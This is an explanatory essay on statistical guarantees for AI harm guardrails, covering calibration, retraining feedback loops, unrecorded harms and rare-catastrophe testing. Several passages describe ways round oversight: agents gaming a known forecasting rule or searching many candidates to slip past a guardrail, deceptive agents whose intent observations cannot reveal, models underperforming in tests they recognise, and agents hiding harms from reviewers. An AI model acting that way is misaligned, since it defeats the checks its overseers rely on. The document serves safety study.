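Online calibration and adaptive conformal inference learn from outcomes after deployment, but Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to use those outcomes to reward or select a predictor. The bank with failure rates of 20% and 90% shows why. Suppose developers compare two versions of a predictor, one that publishes 0.2 and one that publishes 0.9, and keep the one with the lower error after deployment. Both versions are correct, but the developers will tend to keep the one that causes panics. After many rounds, they may unintentionally select a predictor that is good at causing outcomes that are easy to predict.

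Building an online calibration rule into the predictor's own training therefore conflicts with the ban, because the rule would adjust the predictor according to the results of its published answers. This holds even if the rule is a fixed equation that doesn't favor any outcome, since the ban applies to the signal whatever its purpose. The ban would also exclude Boeken and colleagues' improved score, even though that score removes the incentive to cause panics.

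The ban still allows later outcomes to enter a larger dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records of what happened. That leaves developers with three ways to get some of the benefit of feedback.

Developers can calibrate the predictor on fixed historical data and then stop. This follows the rule, but the old cases were collected without the guardrail in place. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital builds an accurate model of survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model appears to get better at distinguishing patients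 who die early from those who live longer.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with two kinds of patient, that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it made no difference to outcomes. Similarly, the guardrail's forecasts of 0.01 and 0.5 are perfectly calibrated before deployment. After deployment, the guardrail blocks every unusual action, so no harm follows the forecasts of 0.5 and the average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.025. Someone who monitored only this error might switch off a guardrail that works perfectly.

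**Periodic retraining.** The next option is to periodically train a new predictor on recent data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzes a simple model of the resulting feedback loop. Suppose people watch a video for 10 minutes because of its quality, plus $\beta$ minutes for each minute the platform forecasts, because the platform promotes videos with high forecasts. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a forecast that starts at 10 minutes rises to 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20, where it equals the actual watch time. If $\beta$ is 1.2, the forecasts go from 10 to about 22, 36 and 54, and keep growing.

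Hardt shows that a penalty on large forecasts, a standard tool in machine learning, can make the loop settle however strongly forecasts influence outcomes. With a penalty weight of 2.4 and $\beta$ at 1.2, the forecast settles at about 4.5 minutes, but people then watch for about 15.5 minutes, 3.4 times as long. Publishing 15.5 minutes as the forecast wouldn't help, because it would raise the watch time to more than 28 minutes. The forecasts still rank videos correctly by quality, which may be enough for a video platform. But a guardrail with a fixed threshold needs accurate values, and an error of that size would turn a 10% risk into a forecast of 3%.

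Conformal prediction has a similar limit. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) seek coverage at the stable point where retraining would settle. They measure the strength of the feedback by a number $L$, where two predictors a distance $d$ apart produce data that differ in total variation by at most $Ld$. For a bank that lends above a credit-score cutoff, $L$ is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. When $L$ is below 1, coverage is possible but takes about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data as it would without feedback, or four times as much at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$.

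When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and useful sets. The proof compares a world where an event is always slightly more likely than its forecast with one where it is always slightly less likely. Retraining pushes the forecast up in the first world until the event is almost certain, and down in the second until it almost never happens. However much data the designer has, the difference between the worlds can be too small to detect, so a safe prediction set has to include both outcomes. This doesn't contradict Perdomo's result, since any forecast in either world is nearly right for the cases it influences, but nobody can tell where repeated retraining will end up.

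*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that recalibrates repeatedly and keeps the risk under control at every stage, not just at the end. That matters for a guardrail, which has to be safe even before the recalibration converges.

Retraining is compatible with the Scientist AI rule because each run fits a fixed dataset, but forecasts from one run can still affect the data for the next. If the first predictor always publishes 0.9 for banks, the next one will train on a record full of failed banks. To avoid concluding that those banks would have failed anyway, it must treat published forecasts as a possible cause of failure, and its data must include different forecasts for similar banks. Hardt's model also requires variation, since three successive forecasts reveal $\beta$ only if they differ. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which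 predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but depositors may not behave as people do in those situations.

An online calibration rule in the scaffold could correct the predictor's answers while keeping feedback out of its training. But the published answers would then depend on the results of earlier ones, so the system as a whole could drift toward a self-fulfilling forecast, even if no part of it prefers one. Bengio and colleagues list acceptable criteria for the scaffold's choices, including calibration on the training data but not calibration after deployment, though they don't present the list as complete.

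Such a layer seems defensible under some restrictions. Its rule should be simple and fixed in advance, since choosing among rules by their results would bring back the selection that the ban is meant to prevent. It should correct only forecasts of what happens if an action goes ahead, and only where publishing the answer could not change that outcome. These restrictions give up some of the benefit of feedback, but they exclude the cases that carry most of the danger.

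### Blocked actions

A correction layer needs outcomes, and blocked actions don't provide any. Suppose the layer forecasts the average harm rate among past unusual actions, starting with 50 harms in 100 cases. If developers record every blocked action as harmless, the average falls to 0.05 after 900 blocks, and the guardrail begins to let unusual actions through, eventually allowing about one in ten, as the smoothly calibrated forecaster does. If developers instead leave blocked actions out of the record, the forecast stays at 0.5, even if a new safety measure makes unusual actions harmless.

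Leaving them out is safer, but the forecast then has no frequency guarantee. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally* correct if it is right about conditions that can arise, and *counterfactually* correct if it is right about conditions that never do. If the guardrail always blocks unusual actions, 0.06, 0.5 and 0.99 are all observationally correct forecasts of the harm those actions would do, because no outcome can contradict them.

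Allowing a few blocked actions at random would restore the guarantee. If the guardrail let through 1% of them, about five unusual actions would go ahead in a stream of 10,000 cases, and two or three would cause harm. This could be acceptable when the harm is a lost file, but not when it is a catastrophe.

A Bayesian posterior gives an answer without any trials. A chemist can say that mixing two substances would cause an explosion even if nobody has mixed them, because the theory behind the prediction has succeeded elsewhere. For such predictions, Bengio and colleagues explicitly require that the causal mechanism behind every future event be identical to one behind some past event. The predictor's theories also cover which observations reach the dataset, so it can take into account why an outcome is missing and needn't treat a blocked action as evidence of safety.

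The answer is reliable only if the theories are. The settled Bayesian in the two-context example would also answer 0.01 for blocked unusual actions. If realizability fails, theories that succeeded on allowed actions may be wrong about blocked ones, because the guardrail selected those for being different.

### Hidden causes

Some questions, such as whether an agent intends to deceive its users, never get an observed answer. Bengio and colleagues call such variables unobservable and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. Calibration requires comparing forecasts with observed outcomes, so one can calibrate forecasts of the agent's actions but not of its intentions.

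Observations change the relative probability of two theories only if the theories give different predictions for them. Suppose one theory holds that an agent is honest, another that it is waiting for a chance to deceive, and their prior probabilities are 90% and 10%. If both predict the same behavior in every observed situation, the posterior for deception stays at its prior value of 10%, even after a million observations. If the second theory instead gives a 1% chance of a visible slip on each occasion, 500 occasions without a slip reduce its posterior to about 0.07%.

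In the first case, even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would report 10% whether or not the agent was deceptive.

### Harms that the records miss

Records can also be wrong, and all these guarantees apply only to recorded outcomes. Suppose only one in ten harms from unusual actions is recorded, because most victims don't know what caused their loss. The recorded rate is then 0.05 instead of 0.5. Forecasts of 0.05 for these actions would be calibrated and multicalibrated, and no distinguisher with access only to the records could separate the simulated outcomes from the recorded ones. With these forecasts, the guardrail would allow every unusual action.

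The Scientist AI design separates a report of harm from the harm itself, but the data determine only the product of the harm rate and the share of harms recorded. A harm rate of 0.05 with perfect recording fits the data exactly as well as a rate of 0.5 with one harm in ten recorded. If the predictor gives these two theories equal priors, its posterior average harm rate is 0.275 and the guardrail blocks the action. If it has no theory in which recording is this poor, it predicts 0.05 however much data it has, and the guardrail allows the action.

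A few careful investigations can settle the question, which more records of the same kind cannot do. If the recording is perfect, none of the unusual actions with a clean record did harm. If it misses nine harms in ten, about 47% of those actions did harm, and investigating ten of them at random would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding no harm. The investigators need a way of detecting harm that doesn't share the weaknesses of the original records, which is hardest when the agent under review has an interest in hiding it.

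## Can a good average record bound the risk of a rare catastrophe?

Even if the records include every harm, a catastrophe can be too rare to appear in them in time. Suppose a designer will accept at most one catastrophic harm per million actions.

### How many harms fit within the guarantee

The simple method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantees a distance to calibration of at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$, or 2,001 over a million rounds. To see what this permits, suppose a forecaster gives every action a zero probability of harm, and $k$ actions do harm. In any perfectly calibrated record, the forecasts add up to the number of harms. If $q_1, \dots, q_T$ are calibrated forecasts for the same outcomes, then

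$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |0-q_t| = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t = k$$

The distance to calibration is therefore exactly $k$. A million forecasts of zero, followed by 2,001 harms, would satisfy the bound, but the designer tolerates only one harm.

The average bound falls slowly as the record grows. It reaches one in a million after about four trillion rounds, and by then it permits four million harms. A better algorithm can't remove the problem either, because Ji and Gu's lower bound implies that no forecaster can guarantee a distance below about 29 over a million rounds.

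The method itself can produce a record almost this bad. Suppose it uses a grid of thousandths and always announces the lowest value it can. Its first forecast is 0. If the action does harm, the method forecasts 0.001 until 999 harmless rounds have offset that harm, then returns to 0. An agent that knows this rule can choose to do harm only when the forecast is 0. Over a million rounds, it will cause 1,000 harms, all with a forecast of 0. Yet changing those 1,000 forecasts to 0.001 would make the record perfectly calibrated, so its distance to calibration is at most 1. A guardrail that blocked actions with a forecast risk above one in a million would have blocked the 999,000 harmless actions and allowed the 1,000 harmful ones.

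### Three million clean trials

The designer could instead test the system directly. If each independent trial has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million or more with 95% confidence requires

$$(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

If one harm occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

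*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, which takes 299 clean results. But a clean result on all 520 prompts provides very weak evidence about whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that, since it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. For rates of one in a million and half that, halving the odds would take about 1.4 million clean results.

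Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a testing campaign would draw harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of safe ones, one campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 comparison. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. Measuring them for a new kind of catastrophe would require examples of systems known to be dangerous.

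The trials also have to be independent. Three million tests that repeat the same thousand situations may reveal little more than a thousand tests would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run without failures can even reduce an assessor's confidence, because it may suggest that the tests are too similar or that the check for failures is broken.

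*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has the more modest goal of limiting the chance of a new *kind* of failure. A failure counts as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't address it. An old kind of failure stays old as the list of known failures grows, so the chance of a new kind can fall but not rise.

This works for failures that developers can observe and then fix. For an irreversible catastrophe, the first failure is the event they are trying to prevent. If the true rate were one in a million, three million real trials would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

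### Relative and absolute error

Guarantees of average calibration limit absolute error. An error of 0.001 hardly matters when the true probability is 0.3, but it is a thousand times the designer's tolerance for catastrophes. Squared error has the same weakness. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecast of zero adds $10^{-12}$ to the expected squared error, and a cautious forecast of one in 100,000 adds 81 times as much, so choosing between them by squared error would favor the forecast of zero.

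Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how to score estimates of probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. One existing measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, depends only on the ratio of the true probability $q$ to the estimate $p$:

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so methods that sometimes return zero can't be compared. Parulekar and Liu's loss keeps this penalty finite and lets the designer choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In small language models, their sampling method generally did best when the two errors counted about equally. A rival method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, which is the more relevant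 case for a guardrail.

Such scores require the true probability, so they can help people choose an estimation method in tests but can't check a forecast about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Estimating rare behavior without waiting for it

A behavior with a probability of one in a million can still occur often in a popular system. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so such a behavior could occur 2,500 times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate these probabilities with far fewer samples.

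Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration by weighting them. If a harmful answer is 3,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as 1/3,000 of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method gave good estimates of probabilities near one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognize harmful answers.

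Other methods look for precursors, which are more common events that tend to come before the harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model partway through its answers. They copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, discard some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average whichever answers they copy, though a poor choice makes it noisier.

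The same idea can apply to an agent's actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to steal a password, disable an alarm and open a valve, in that order. If each step succeeds at most 1% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. Testers could establish this with 95% confidence if the agent failed in all of about 410 attempts at each step, which takes about 1,230 trials in total instead of three million. To test the later steps, they can start some trials with the password already stolen, and use a dummy valve.

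The saving holds only if there is no other route to the catastrophe and the later trials are realistic. An agent clever enough to steal the password may be better than average at disabling alarms. Dummy valves are also a problem because, as Kaur notes, models can deliberately underperform in tests they recognize.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small set to predict the highest risk in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But they assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

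### An agent that searches for mistakes

Suppose a guardrail blocks 99.9% of harmful actions and gives the other 0.1% a forecast near zero. An agent tries 5,000 different harmful candidates, and the guardrail's mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

On average, five get through. The agent might cause harm without wanting to, if it is looking for profitable actions in an area where the most profitable ones are harmful.

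The guardrail's earlier record could have been excellent. Suppose 10,000 of a million past proposals were harmful, and the guardrail missed ten of them. It gave those ten the same forecast of harm, 0.00001, as the 990,000 harmless actions. That forecast was almost exactly calibrated, because about one in 100,000 of these actions was harmful. After the agent's search, every action that gets through does harm, so the same forecast is too low by a factor of 100,000.

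| Guarantee | Does it hold for the actions the agent selects? |
|---|---|
| Calibration on past data | No |
| Multicalibration or outcome indistinguishability on past data | Only if a group or distinguisher can pick out these actions, and the permitted error is far below 0.00001, their share of past cases |
| Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control | No, because these actions are not exchangeable with the calibration cases |
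| Online calibration and adaptive conformal inference | Yes, but only as an average over many rounds, which may include many harms |
| Highest estimate among plausible theories | Yes, for every action at once, if the true theory is in the plausible set |

Searching through rewordings of a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer from a real model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was just under one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording most likely to produce one. Repeating the same request can also produce a harmful answer. The first answer from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but when they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests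 produced at least one harmful answer.

To keep the chance of a miss below 1% over 5,000 tries, the guardrail would have to miss only two harmful actions in a million. The designer could instead limit the agent to ten tries, which is much easier, provided that the agent can't practice on a copy of the guardrail or a good imitation of it.

In their 2026 argument about Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The argument excludes adversarial queries and harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But selection also matters here, because a searching agent can coordinate the errors itself by collecting unrelated mistakes and using them together.

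### The worst case over plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues proved a Bayesian limit on harm in 2024 that covers every action at once. If the true theory is in the plausible set, no action's true risk exceeds the limit, however many actions the agent searches through.

A real guardrail would compute this limit with a neural network, and the agent could search for the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. The guardrail in their bandit experiment was overcautious, and a threshold of one in a million would make it more so, because a single plausible theory with an estimate above that threshold is enough to block an action.

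The posterior average avoids that veto, but at this scale it is still sensitive to unlikely theories. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.01% that gives an action a 1% chance of catastrophe adds one in a million to the average risk, which is the entire allowance. The decision then depends on small differences in posterior probability among theories that the data may barely have tested.

### Theories that leave some things open

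A third option is also to consider the worst case, but to allow theories to be incomplete. In imprecise probability, a field that Isaac Levi and Peter Walley helped establish, a belief can be a *credal set*, which is a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members.

In the two-context example, an incomplete theory might be that ordinary actions do harm at most 2% of the time, while unusual ones may do harm with any frequency. This theory is true, although both of the Bayesian's complete theories are false. Its upper bounds on the probability of harm are 0.02 for ordinary actions and 1 for unusual ones, so a guardrail that used these bounds would make every decision correctly.

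A player can also learn which incomplete theory to use. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a game in which each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary chooses a distribution from that set in every round. The player tries to earn as much as the true hypothesis about the arms can guarantee. Suppose one arm's average reward can range from 0.4 to 0.9, and another's from 0.5 to 0.6. The second arm guarantees more, so a player who earns 0.5 per round has met the target, even if the first arm would have yielded 0.9 throughout. Kosoy bounds the player's shortfall for certain classes of hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this target is easier to reach than the performance of the best hypothesis in hindsight.

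Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, extends the approach to agents that plan over time. An agent that updates every distribution in a credal set separately may abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst distribution after an observation may differ from the worst one for the whole plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesian beliefs include an offset as well as probabilities. The offset records what the plan would have earned if the observation had been different, which keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan.

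These methods still need a weaker form of realizability, since one of the sets has to contain the truth. Wider sets are more likely to contain it but are less useful. For example, the theory that anything can happen is certainly true, but it would block every action. To allow an action under the designer's tolerance, a theory has to rule out every harm probability above one in a million. Direct trials can seldom support such a claim, so the support usually has to come from an argument about how things work, for example that a valve has no electronic controls.

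Imprecise beliefs can also prevent learning. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and has no other opinion about its failure rate. One prior consistent with this puts all 90% on a failure rate of zero. A single failure then rules out that rate, and no number of later successes can restore the engineer's worst-case confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that avoiding this requires prior beliefs about at least three ranges of failure rates. For example, the engineer could also assign a 30% probability to rates between one in a million and one in 10,000.

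*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a way for a controller to learn while obeying a safety rule. For each action, a model gives a set of possible next states, and the controller takes the action only if all of those states are safe and leave it with another safe action. It never breaks the rule if the sets always contain the real next state. Each step provides data that can shrink the sets and make more actions available. In tests on standard control tasks, the range of safe actions grew without any violations.

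Yang and colleagues also prove that safe data can't extend this range without an assumption that connects familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, if a car stops within 20 meters from 40 km/h, and we assume that each extra km/h adds at most 2 meters, we can conclude that it will stop within 30 meters from 45 km/h without testing it at that speed. For a new kind of catastrophe, we would need a similar assumption connecting harmless actions to dangerous ones, and harmless trials alone couldn't confirm it.
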